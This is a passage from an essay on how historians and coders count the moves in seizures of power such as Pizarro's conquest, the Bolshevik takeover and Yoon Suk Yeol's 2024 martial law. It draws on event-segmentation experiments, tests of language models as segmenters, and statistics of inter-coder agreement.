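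Another was the Cabinet meeting just before the broadcast. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes the July ruling that Yoon had violated ministers' right to deliberate. Yoon called 11 ministers to his office, and several said he only told them his decision. Nine others were not invited or heard too late.

It is still unclear how many orders the meeting took. Prosecutors said that Yoon first called in six ministers without planning a formal meeting, then summoned more when the prime minister suggested making up a quorum. Yoon testified that he had planned a meeting all along, and prosecutors charged him with perjury. *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that his acquittal became final in November. He was acquitted only because the evidence against him was too weak, and the judges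 didn't have to find his account true, so a coder could still record one order or two.

The remaining operation was a series of drone flights over Pyongyang. North Korea complained of three in October 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had sent south. The trial court rejected this explanation, partly because the flights continued when there were no balloons, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026).

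On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence in that case from 30 years to 23. It upheld the central finding that he had approved the flights to create conditions for declaring martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Counting the preparations brings the total to 12 operations, between 15 and 28 orders, and two campaigns, one to create a pretext and one to paralyse the Assembly.

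### When the Seoul plot began

Judges and prosecutors have given very different dates for the start of the plot. The trial court that convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 thought he had decided on martial law only two days beforehand. *Private Use of Military Power, Betrayal of the People* (Jang, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that such a poorly prepared declaration was unlikely to have been planned for long. Poor preparation is fairly weak evidence of a late decision, since people can spend months on a bad plan. The judges in the drone case traced the preparations to September 2024 and noted that Yoon had talked about emergency powers in 2023.

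Prosecutors put the start before October 2023. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) reports that they relied on a notebook kept by Noh in their appeal against the February judgment. It contained step-by-step plans, lists of people to detain and notes on appointing generals, which prosecutors matched with real appointments. The February court couldn't tell when Noh had written it, and the trial court in the drone case excluded it from evidence. If the appeal judges accept the prosecutors' dating, some of those appointments could count as moves, and the longer window would grow from about two months to more than a year.

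A coder who starts the count two days before the declaration would include the Cabinet meeting but not the drone flights. The insurrection case was still under appeal in late November 2026, so the count could change even without new facts about the night itself.

### Decisive moves in a failed attempt

Yoon failed, so none of his moves passes the but-for test, but a coder can still ask which operation would have saved martial law if it had worked. The motion needed at least 151 votes and got 190, so the police and soldiers would have had to stop another 40 of those lawmakers from voting, perhaps by tightening the blockade or removing lawmakers from the chamber. The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. The choices that mattered most were therefore made mostly by Yoon's opponents, or by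 his own subordinates who held back.

An earlier deployment might also have changed the result. Prosecutors quote Yoon as telling a general he had wanted to move troops before declaring martial law, but that everyone had opposed it. If the quotation is accurate, this was a real alternative, and it would have put soldiers at the Assembly before the lawmakers arrived.

The troop deployment is the only operation with a good case for passing the probability test. It would pass if it raised martial law's chance of survival from 0.15 to 0.35. *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024), from the Associated Press, reports that more than 150 lawmakers had reached the Assembly by around midnight and that the first soldiers entered the grounds at 12.07. If most of those lawmakers were already inside the building, the soldiers came too late to raise the chance that much. But the Constitutional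 Court found that Yoon ordered people pulled out because there wasn't yet a quorum, which suggests that many lawmakers hadn't reached the chamber.

According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the February court repeatedly described sending the army to the Assembly as Yoon's decisive act, and held that an unlawful declaration of martial law wasn't insurrection in itself. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes the same judgment as resting on a series of acts, including the blockade, the attempted arrests and the attempt to control the election commission. The Constitutional Court divided the events differently. According to *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, by the judge Eungi Hong, it examined five actions: the declaration, the deployment of troops and police, the ban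 on politics, the raid on the election commission and the attempt to track former judges.

A coder could therefore take one, three or five decisive acts from the courts, but each count comes from a legal question. The February judges asked what made Yoon's conduct a crime, and the Constitutional Court asked whether he had broken the law seriously enough to lose his office. The raid on the election commission mattered to both courts, but it is hard to see how it could have stopped the vote.

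### The three cases together

The last two columns count the operations that pass each test.

| Case and window | Campaigns | Operations | Orders | But-for | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, to the capture of Atahualpa | 1 | 4 | At least 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Peru, to the fall of Vilcabamba | 5 | 20 | Hundreds | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Petrograd, 24 to 26 October | 1 or 2 | 15 | At least 18 | 1 | 0 |
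| Petrograd, to the end of the Assembly | 3 or 4 | 24 | Hundreds | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul, hours of martial law | 1 | 9 | 12 to 22 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Seoul, with preparations | 2 | 12 | 15 to 28 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The choice of window changes which case looks more complicated. Peru's count rises from 4 operations in the shorter windows to 20 in the longer ones, while Seoul's rises only from 9 to 12.

How finely a coder divides the operations can also change the order of the cases. Ten of the 15 operations in the shorter Petrograd window captured places or services that helped the Bolsheviks control the city. A coder who thought the committee was waiting for one result, control of the city, could merge those ten into a single operation. Petrograd would then have six operations, fewer than Seoul. The written rule leaves open whether capturing a post office counts as a result in its own right.

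The counts of decisive moves are much closer together, ranging from zero to three. We may learn little about seizures of power from this. With a threshold of 0.20, the probability test could hardly have produced large counts, and the but-for test excludes all of Yoon's moves because he lost. A different coder could also have chosen other probabilities without contradicting the historical evidence.

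### How the storyteller affects the count

Timelines of the same night in Seoul differ in how many entries they have. The Associated Press timeline has seven. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024), from the Korea Herald, has 14 up to the formal end of martial law, and Hong and colleagues list 26 for the same period.

Only Hong and colleagues state a rule. They selected events that the Yonhap news agency had covered as breaking news and merged headlines about the same event. This makes the timeline easier to check, but the entries reflect what the agency considered urgent. Five of the 26 report reactions from American officials or members of Congress, and several more describe what Yoon's opponents did.

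A timeline with more entries doesn't always cover more operations. Of the nine operations that night, the timeline by Hong and colleagues includes six, the Associated Press timeline four and the Korea Herald timeline three. The Korea Herald timeline has twice as many entries as the Associated Press one, but it omits the ban on political activity. It also lists the soldiers' attempt to enter the building and their success eleven minutes later as separate entries, though both belong to the same operation.

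The three timelines' entries for that night omit the raid on the election commission, the order to drag out lawmakers and the attempt to cut off power and water. Journalists couldn't yet know about orders given in private. Hong and colleagues added the first two a week later, when commanders described their orders to a parliamentary committee. A coder would have found at most six operations in the news reports available on 4 December, but nine in the later hearings and judgments.

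Old conquests have fewer witnesses, and narrators tend to write most about the dramatic parts. Kokotajlo's seven bullet points on Pizarro contain 11 of the 20 operations in the table for Peru. The point about the civil war and the plague contains none, while another contains six: Manco's coronation, the four lost columns and the defence of Cuzco. The first four points deal with 1532. The last two cover nearly four decades and give no number for the "various rebellions" they mention. The table has the same weakness, with four operations in the first eight weeks and only 16 in the next forty years.

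Kokotajlo's three points on Afonso leave out even more than the nine on Cortés. Later in the post, Kokotajlo mentions that Afonso conquered Malacca against a rival's orders and fought many battles to capture or hold ports. Counting each bullet point as a move would give Afonso's seven years of fighting a third as many moves as Cortés's two years in Mexico.

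## Experiments on how people divide a sequence into events

Timelines of the night in Seoul differ partly because their writers knew different facts. Psychologists can remove that difference by showing everyone the same film and asking them where one event ends and the next begins. People tend to agree about where the main breaks fall, but they can differ widely in how many breaks they mark.

### Pressing a button

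Newtson (1977), in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, describes a method from 1973 that psychologists still use. A viewer watches a film and presses a button whenever one meaningful action ends and a different one begins. The experimenter can ask for the smallest actions that seem natural and meaningful (a fine grain) or the largest (a coarse grain), or leave the choice to the viewer. There are no right answers. One version of the instructions gives the example of somebody who turns, walks over, pushes a door closed, turns and walks back. A viewer might see this as five actions or as one, closing the door.

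Newtson built on a 1963 experiment by Dickman, who wrote the tiny actions in a film on numbered cards and asked people to group the cards into "happenings". People agreed better than chance about the overall pattern, but they agreed better than chance on whether to divide at only half of the individual points. They disagreed mostly about the size of the happenings, because they were working at different levels of the same hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

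In *Human brain activity time-locked to perceptual event boundaries*, Zacks, Braver and colleagues later measured how small units fit inside large ones. They showed 16 people four short films of household jobs such as making a bed and ironing a shirt. Everyone saw each film three times, first with no task, then pressing a button to mark the breaks between large units in one viewing and small units in the other. The breaks between large units fell an average of 1.54 seconds from the nearest break between small ones, which was 4.20 seconds closer than if the two sets had been unrelated. Brain scans also showed changes in activity at these moments during the first viewing, before anyone knew about the button, which suggests that people divide what they see into events without being asked.

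Unit lengths varied much more. Small units lasted 11.3 seconds on average, but one person's averaged 4.26 seconds and another's 23.2. Large units averaged 31.2 seconds, with individual averages ranging from 18.3 to 48. One viewer's smallest units were therefore longer, on average, than another's largest. At these averages, a five-minute film would have between 13 and 70 small units, or between 6 and 16 large ones, depending on the viewer.

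### How many breaks people mark

Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The shape of action*, describe people as remarkably consistent, both with one another and with themselves, in where they mark breaks. People can be consistent in this way even when they mark very different numbers of breaks. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, report on 205 people who listened to "Pieman", a seven-and-a-half-minute story, and pressed a key whenever one natural and meaningful unit ended. They marked 26 breaks on average, with a range of 3 to 86. When they heard the story again, the average was 24 and the range was 3 to 72.

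Researchers then pooled the presses and looked for moments when many people pressed at about the same time. They found 19 shared breaks in the first hearing and 20 in the second, even though individual counts differed by a factor of nearly thirty.

A group count can be stable without being right, because it depends on how researchers combine the presses and how many people must agree before a moment counts as a break. Ten listeners to a longer story, "Tunnel Under the World", marked 73 breaks on average, but the pooled record contained only 30. If many coders divided a coup into events, their pooled total could likewise be steady from one group of coders to the next, yet less than half the number a typical coder marked.

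The usual score for agreement makes this easy to miss. Psychologists correlate one person's breaks with those of the rest of the group, and then calculate

(r − lowest possible r) / (highest possible r − lowest possible r).

Here r is the correlation, and the two limits are the lowest and highest correlations the person could have gotten with the same number of presses. Suppose one coder marks five moves in a coup, and a second marks the same five and fifteen more. Each gets a perfect score of 1 against the other, although the second coder's count is four times the first's.

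The number of breaks also depends on the viewer's circumstances. Newtson showed 60 men a tape of somebody trying to build a tower from construction toys in three minutes. Some viewers would receive $2 if he finished in time, some would receive 25 cents, and the rest had nothing at stake. Those who could win $2 marked 12 actions on average, compared with 22 and 21 in the other groups. This contradicted the obvious prediction that people with more at stake would divide the action more finely. Newtson suspected that the money had made them more excited, and found some support in a second experiment, in which bursts of noise also seemed to lower the count, though that difference was only marginally significant. The first result still shows that people can count the same sequence differently for reasons unrelated to it, and coders of a recent coup may care strongly about who wins.

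### Training people to a number

Psychologists at Cornell University have tested how many people it takes to find the shared breaks. Sixty-four people watched excerpts from two feature films in a laboratory, and 72 watched videos of household activities online. The researchers drew thousands of smaller groups from these participants and checked whether agreement within a film was higher than random presses, or presses for a different film, would produce. A single study needed 6 to 18 people to detect the difference reliably, depending on the measure and the material. The shared breaks could differ by several seconds between very small groups.

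Most projects could not assign this many people to read about each coup. Fewer might be enough if the coders have a detailed codebook and time to reread, since the participants at Cornell had only vague instructions and had to press a button while the film was running.

Before the main task, participants practised on a short clip until their number of presses fell within a set range. For a 90-second clip in the laboratory, the range was 15 to 36 presses at the fine grain and 3 to 8 at the coarse grain. The researchers based the ranges on earlier experiments and pilot data, and used them to try to make participants behave more alike and to keep the two grains distinct.

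Training participants this way is sensible preparation for a study of where breaks fall, but it makes the totals hard to use as evidence of how many units people naturally see. Participants could press as often as they liked in the real films, but by then they had learnt roughly how often the experimenters expected them to press. If a team trained its coders on a practice coup until each of them found between five and eight moves, the coders would probably find a similar number in the next coup of the same length, mostly because of the training. Even the permitted ranges were wide, with the upper limit more than double the lower one at both grains.

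### Endings and beginnings

People agree much more closely on a count when the units already have names. In *A Goal Bias in Action*, Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017) asked ten figure-skating trainers to watch Michelle Kwan's short programme from the 1998 Olympics, which lasts just under three minutes. The trainers named each sequence they saw and chose the exact frames where it began and ended, rewinding as often as they wanted. They named eight different sequences in total. All ten trainers named six of these, eight named a seventh, and five named the last, a passage of circular footwork, so each trainer counted between six and eight sequences.

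The rules of figure skating helped, because they required eight elements in a short programme, and trainers teach and judge skaters by those elements. Nobody has written such rules for coups. A codebook could similarly list kinds of move, such as capturing a broadcaster or arresting a minister, but coders would then tend to find the listed moves and miss the others.

The trainers agreed more closely on endings than on beginnings. For the six sequences that everyone named, the earliest and latest choices of ending were 1.85 seconds apart on average, compared with 3.28 seconds for beginnings. A triple flip ends when the skater lands, but one trainer might mark its beginning at the jump and another at the approach.

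Levine and colleagues then had 25 other skating experts press a key while the routine played, without rewinding. On average, their presses matched 5.6 of the six endings and 3.9 of the six beginnings. People with little knowledge of skating matched fewer of both, but they also matched more endings than beginnings. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which told people to press when one unit ended and another began.

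Observers may also agree more about when a move in a seizure of power ends than about when it begins. Many people witness the moment a ministry falls, but the operation to take it may have begun months earlier with an order, a rehearsal or a conversation. The judges and prosecutors in Seoul agreed on when martial law ended but put the start of the plot more than a year apart. Coders might therefore agree more often if they identified moves by their results, though this would work badly for gradual pressure such as a blockade.

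### The parts of a film

Most of these experiments used material lasting a few minutes. In *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, Cutting and Armstrong studied longer units, closer in scale to a campaign. Students watched seven feature films and had several days to divide each one into two to six parts, using a written summary. They also wrote an essay justifying their choices. The agreement figures below are average correlations between each student's division and the combined divisions of the others.

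| Film | Students | Average number of parts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Passage to Marseille* (1944) | 16 | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| *Wings* (1927) | 13 | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| *Rope* (1948) | 16 | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| *Grand Hotel* (1932) | 16 | 4.4 | 0.37 |
| *Ordinary People* (1980) | 17 | 4.8 | 0.36 |
| *All About Eve* (1950) | 17 | 4.7 | 0.30 |
| *Source Code* (2011) | 16 | 4.8 | 0.25 |

The listeners to "Pieman" chose many of the same breaks, but their totals differed widely. Totals for *Source Code* varied less than for any other film, but the students agreed least about where its parts began. At least three students chose each of ten different places, although a division into five parts needs only four breaks. Half of all the students' divisions had exactly five parts. Similar totals from several coders are therefore weak evidence that they found the same moves, especially when the instructions allow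 only a narrow range.

Viewers agreed much more about where to divide *Passage to Marseille* because its flashbacks inside flashbacks provide obvious boundaries. *Source Code* switches between two locations at least 27 times. A coup in which several groups act at once in different parts of a city is probably more like *Source Code*.

In the films other than *Rope*, which has no scene changes, the students placed 322 of their 353 breaks between large parts at a change of scene. So small units nest inside large ones in whole films, as they do in household jobs.

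In six of the seven films, many students also marked a break at an early turning point, such as the incident that sets the plot going. The film scholars whose divisions Cutting and Armstrong used for comparison treat these incidents as part of a film's opening section. The scholar David Bordwell divides *Source Code* into three parts, while the students averaged nearly five. Similarly, ordinary readers might treat the first shots of a coup as a separate stage, while experts might treat them as part of the preparations.

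The students also outperformed 86 people online who had read only the summaries. This is discouraging for research on coups, because coders nearly always work from somebody else's summary. But the online group may have put in less effort than the students, even though the researchers excluded more than half of the original 201 participants, mostly for rushing or ignoring instructions.

### Language models as coders

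Asking dozens of people to divide each account of a coup would be expensive, so a language model that could do it reliably would be useful. Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They then repeated the request with the word "long" before "event".

| Story | Events in the listeners' pooled record | GPT-3, "events" | GPT-3, "long events" |
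|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman" | 19 or 20 | 23 | 14 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 88 | 59 |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 139 | 76 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt cut the number of events GPT-3 marked by between a third and nearly a half. Without it, GPT-3 marked more events in "Tunnel Under the World" than any of the ten listeners did. Repeated runs with the same wording gave similar totals, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a prompt for a property of the story.

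GPT-3's breaks matched the pooled record better than chance in all three stories. Michelmann and colleagues also report that GPT-3's breaks were closer to that record than the average person's. For the first hearing of "Pieman", GPT-3 disagreed with the record at about 26% of sentence endings and the average listener at 28%. But this measure favors anyone who marks few breaks. The published distances imply that the story has 94 sentence endings, so somebody who marked no breaks would disagree only at the 19 shared breaks, or about 20% of the time, which is less than either GPT-3 or the average listener.

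Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, compared newer language models with 20 readers. The readers drew lines between the large events in three passages of about 1,500 words, printed without paragraph breaks, from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 3.0 on the same passages 20 times at each of three settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is.

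| Model | Temperature | Number of events compared with readers | Agreement between runs, compared with agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | No significant difference | Higher |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | No significant difference | Higher |
| GPT-4 | 1 | More | No significant difference |
| LLaMA 3.0 | 0 | More | Higher |
| LLaMA 3.0 | 0.5 | More | No significant difference |
| LLaMA 3.0 | 1 | More | Lower |

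The high agreement at temperature 0 is weak evidence of accuracy, because 20 runs of one model are not independent in the way 20 readers are. Comparing the models with the readers is more informative. The researchers split the readers into two groups of ten and found that GPT-4, at the two lower temperatures, shared a larger proportion of breaks with the first group than the second group did. LLaMA 3.0 always shared a smaller proportion than the second group.

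In a further test, Panela and colleagues gave 11 people the passages with lines already drawn, some at GPT-4's breaks and others in the middle of its events. People were fairly confident that the lines at GPT-4's breaks marked real breaks, but on average they neither accepted nor rejected the lines in the middle of events. Coders who review a model's list of proposed moves may therefore let doubtful ones through.

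GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 are well behind current models, but research from 2026 still relies on checks of this kind. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a language model to extract 23,355 main events from 2,000 stories that four models had written. The stories averaged 11.7 events each, and the averages for individual models ranged from 9.1 to 13.5. Three people checked the events from 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of those events. This is good evidence that the model rarely listed something trivial, but it doesn't show how many main events the three would have found without seeing the model's list.

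Written rules can make a model's choices easier to inspect. Sariñana (2026), in *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics*, gave a model explicit rules for where an event begins and ends. The model then divided interviews with five people into 256 events, each linked to the passage it came from. A historian could check a list of moves the same way, by rereading the sentence each move came from.

### Dividing party manifestos

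In a long-running political science project, trained coders split party manifestos into "quasi-sentences", each containing one political statement, and give each statement one of 56 codes for its subject. A sentence that promises lower taxes and more police would normally contain two quasi-sentences. Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011), in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*, explain how they recorded both the divisions and the codes from the coders' handwritten marks. With both recorded, researchers can see whether two coders disagreed about what a statement meant or had already split the text differently.

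Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, argue that coders can use ordinary sentences instead of quasi-sentences. Ordinary sentences are much easier to identify, since punctuation marks where most of them end. The manifesto project has nevertheless kept its quasi-sentences, and *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text* (2025) tests several ways for models to find and classify them in one process. Earlier automatic methods needed someone to divide the text first. The new methods achieved competitive accuracy on manifestos, and the researchers then used them to trace the positions of four British parties through three decades of parliamentary debates.

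How coders divide a text matters more for counting moves than for studying manifestos, where researchers often want to know what share of the text deals with a topic such as defence. If a coder splits every statement in two, the shares stay the same, but a count of moves would double. Whole sentences would also be a poor unit for a coup, because a historian can describe the capture of three railway stations in one sentence and the weather in a full page.

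### From household jobs to power struggles

A person filmed making a bed does one thing at a time, but in Petrograd several groups took stations, bridges and offices during the same night, so one operation could end while another was half finished. The button method produces a single sequence of units and cannot record this overlap. Coders could divide each group's actions separately, but they would then need a rule for operations that involved more than one group.

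Written history also has gaps that a film doesn't. Of these experiments, *Events shape long-term memory for story information* (Smith, Kurby and Bailey, 2023) is the closest to historical material, because it had people read stories about fictional historical events. It studied how the division into events affects what readers remember, not how many events a story contains.

The experiments also don't measure which events mattered. According to a theory that Levine and colleagues describe, people constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a break when their predictions fail. If so, breaks mark surprising moments, which need not affect a coup's outcome. Every reader might mark a break when a minister escapes through a window, even if the escape changed nothing. Readers would have no reason to mark one when a garrison stays in its barracks as everybody expected, even if the outcome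 depended on it.

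## How disagreement between coders distorts comparisons

Two coders who read the same history of a coup can count the same number of decisive moves but have different moves in mind. They can also report very different counts and still agree that one coup took twice as many moves as another. Agreement coefficients, the usual statistics for how far coders agree beyond chance, are good at detecting mismatched moves but don't reliably show whether a comparison between coups is sound.

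### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders receive the same list of ten moves by a colonel and mark the ones they consider decisive.

| Move | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the telephone lines | | |
| Blocks a bridge | | |
| Takes the palace | Decisive | Decisive |
| Arrests the president | Decisive | Decisive |
| Takes the airport | Decisive | |
| Takes the army headquarters | Decisive | |
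| Broadcasts a proclamation | | Decisive |
| Wins over the navy | | Decisive |
| Imposes a curfew | | |
| Closes a newspaper | | |

Each coder counts four of the ten moves as decisive, but they chose only two of the same moves. They agree about six moves, the two that both marked and the four that neither did, so their percent agreement is 60%.

Luck alone would have produced most of that. If each coder had marked four moves at random, the chance that both marked a given move would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the chance that neither did would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. That makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

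(0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17.

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The coders disagree about four moves in ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. The expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 20, of which 8 are "decisive" and 12 are "not decisive", will differ. This is 2 × 8 × 12 / (20 × 19), or about 0.505, which gives an alpha of about 0.21. Alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing data, and with numerical codes, where researchers can treat a difference of ten as worse than a difference of one.

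An alpha of 0.667 is a common minimum for acceptable data, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of these measures, notes that researchers don't all accept the same thresholds. The alpha for these two coders is far below that minimum, even though their totals are identical.

Percent agreement misleads most when decisive moves are rare. If two coders each mark 2 moves out of 100 but mark none of the same ones, they agree on 96% of the moves, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a less extreme example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, exactly as often as chance would predict. Kappa can also be low when coders agree on nearly everything, so James recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where the coders disagree.

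### When coders also choose the units

Coders of a real coup would have no list of ten moves, so they would have to divide the story into moves themselves. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, criticises a 1950 coefficient that compared only how many units two observers had found, without checking whether they had counted the same ones. Krippendorff's version of alpha for unitizing compares the stretches of the record that each coder marked.

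For example, coder A might mark three moves, from midnight to 2 am, from 4 to 6 am and from 8 to 10 am. Coder B also marks three two-hour moves, each starting an hour later. Within each pair of moves, the coders overlap for one hour and differ for two, so the observed disagreement is two hours. If we ignore what kind of move each one is, the expected disagreement for two units of lengths a and b is

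(a² + b²) / (a + b),

which is also two hours here. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/2, or 0. The coders agree on the total, and every move overlaps with its counterpart, but they have done no better than chance.

An agreement score may be too harsh on coders who find the same moves but mark them as starting at different points. Coder A might start each of three moves when a colonel gives the order, and coder B when the soldiers arrive. James describes an alternative measure, gamma, which first matches up the units that different coders marked and then scores the differences in position and category.

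### How a ratio of 2 becomes 6 or two thirds

Now suppose the coders count the moves in a spring coup and an autumn coup, and B divides events more finely than A.

| Who counted | Spring coup | Autumn coup | Autumn count / spring count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counted both | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| B counted both | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| A counted spring, B counted autumn | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| B counted spring, A counted autumn | 12 | 8 | 2/3 |

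Both coders find that the autumn coup took twice as many moves as the spring coup. But if A counts one coup and B the other, the ratio can triple, or the spring coup can appear to have taken more moves. A three-to-one gap between coders is plausible, since compilers' totals for Syrian coups ranged from 8 to 18.

A simple model shows why:

ln(count) = case effect + coder effect + noise.

The case effect is how many moves the coup tends to have, whoever counts them. The coder effect is a coder's habit of dividing events finely or coarsely, and the noise is everything else that shifts a particular count. When one coder counts both coups, the coder effect is in both logarithms and cancels when we subtract. If there is no noise, the difference is then ln 2, or 0.69. When different coders count them, the gap between the coders, here ln 3 or 1.10, remains. It raises the difference to ln 6, or 1.79,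 if B counts the autumn coup, and lowers it to ln(2/3), or −0.41, if A does. The order of the coups reverses whenever the gap between the coders is larger than the gap between the cases and has the opposite sign.

Agreement coefficients don't measure whether disagreement between coders distorts a comparison. If we treat the four counts as ordinary numbers, alpha is about −0.07, even though the coders agree perfectly on the ratio. A researcher who only wanted to know which coup was longer might discard usable data because of the low alpha.

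The coder effect cancels only for ratios. The table doesn't show whether the spring coup took 4 moves or 12, so anyone who needs an actual number as a benchmark still faces the disagreement between A and B. Subtracting the counts doesn't remove it either, because A finds 4 more moves in the autumn coup than in the spring coup, while B finds 12 more.

The disagreement also doesn't cancel if the coders differ by something other than a constant multiple. Suppose A counts 4 moves in one coup and 8 in another, and B counts the same moves plus eight meetings before each coup. B's totals are then 12 and 16, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. Or B might divide street fighting finely and negotiations coarsely, so that the gap between the coders depends on the coup. The model also breaks down when a coder finds no decisive moves, which can easily happen in a failed attempt, because zero has no logarithm.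 Statisticians would usually handle this by modelling the logarithm of the expected count.

To estimate the noise in a coder's counts, researchers need the same coder to count the same coup again after a long break. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries and only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. One person's readings are weak evidence, especially as this person had invented the labels. But they make it plausible that a coder who returned to a coup a few months later could find much the same moves and still change many judgments about which were decisive.

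### What sharing cases and reporting ranges can fix

The most reliable remedy is for every coder to code every case. Any constant coder effect then drops out of the ratios, and researchers can see whether the gap between coders changes from case to case. But ten coders and thirty cases make 300 readings, and few people could work through the sources for Peru, Petrograd and Seoul equally well. If coders have to split the cases, researchers can at least assign the cases at random. If one coder handled all the conquests and another all the modern coups, researchers couldn't tell a difference between the periods from a difference between the coders.

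If coders can't all code every case, they can all code a few practice cases. If A finds 5 moves in a practice coup and B finds 15, a researcher can divide B's other counts by three. This turns B's 24 for the autumn coup into 8, which is twice A's count of 4 for the spring coup. With only one practice case, though, the correction is noisy. If B had found 20 moves in the practice coup, the researcher would divide by four and get 6 for the autumn coup, which is 1.5 times A's count for the spring coup.

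Many projects train coders on practice cases, which the coders discuss until they agree. Other people may not be able to reproduce that agreement. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) discuss a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit or shift blame in statements about European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suspect that the original team had settled some distinctions in conversation and never written them down. A team that counts moves should therefore write each convention into the codebook and test the codebook on people who missed the discussions.

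When coders disagree because they count at different levels, it helps to report several grains. If A counts operations and B counts orders, and each reports both, they may agree that the spring coup had 4 operations and 12 orders. This helps less if they disagree about what an operation is. The team would also need a separate agreement coefficient for each grain. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of having people rate translations. One method had the highest alpha for whole documents, 0.186, and the lowest for segments, 0.155, although the change in ranking was at least partly an artefact of the study's design.

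Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but it can hide what the coders agree on. Both coders found twice as many moves in the autumn coup as in the spring coup. Yet the range would be 4 to 12 for the spring and 8 to 24 for the autumn, and because these overlap, a reader might conclude that nobody knows which coup took more moves. The range should describe whatever is being compared, so here a researcher would calculate each coder's ratio first and then report the range of ratios.

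### How V-Dem adjusts for its experts

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has this problem on a large scale. More than 4,200 experts rate features of political systems around the world, and usually about five work independently on each country and year. For example, they rate how far a state respects freedom from political killings, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that one expert may rate as "somewhat" what another would rate as "mostly".

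Their statistical model treats a rating as the result of two steps. An expert perceives the true situation with some random error, then compares that perception with personal thresholds for each answer. Suppose two experts both perceive a country as 0.5 on the underlying scale. If one requires at least 0.3 for "mostly respected" and the other requires 0.8, they will give it a 3 and a 2, though they see exactly the same thing. The probability that an expert gives a particular answer is

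F((upper threshold − true level) / typical error) − F((lower threshold − true level) / typical error),

where F is the cumulative normal curve and the two thresholds are the limits of that answer. Pemstein and colleagues estimate the thresholds, the typical errors and the true levels together. Experts with smaller errors have more influence on the result.

V-Dem's model can adjust for differences in experts' strictness only if their ratings overlap. Most experts rate a single country, and if all five experts on one country were unusually strict, their ratings would look like those of a worse country with ordinary experts. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several more countries for one year. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. An expert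 who gives the vignettes lower scores than everybody else probably has stricter thresholds, and the model adjusts that expert's ratings of real countries accordingly.

The adjustments matter most for comparisons across long periods. Experts on the nineteenth century also rated the years 1900 to 1920, and many gave those years higher scores than experts on the modern period did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less free before 1900, so the historical experts had lower standards. A study of seizures of power could easily have the same problem. A specialist on the conquistadors, used to sparse chronicles, might count a scouting trip as a decisive move when a specialist on modern coups would ignore it.

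Such a study could write its own vignettes, each a page about an invented coup, and have every coder count the moves in all of them. The researchers could then estimate how high or low each coder tends to count. They would learn less about how coders handle a 600-page history, where much of the work is deciding what to extract, and their statistical model would have to handle counts instead of a five-point scale.

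Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes that experts have no biases other than differences in thresholds. They also note that an expert may apply different thresholds to different countries. The expert's effect then doesn't cancel out when those countries are compared. If every expert makes the same mistake, the model can't detect it, because it relies on disagreement between experts.

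### Whether the experts have drifted

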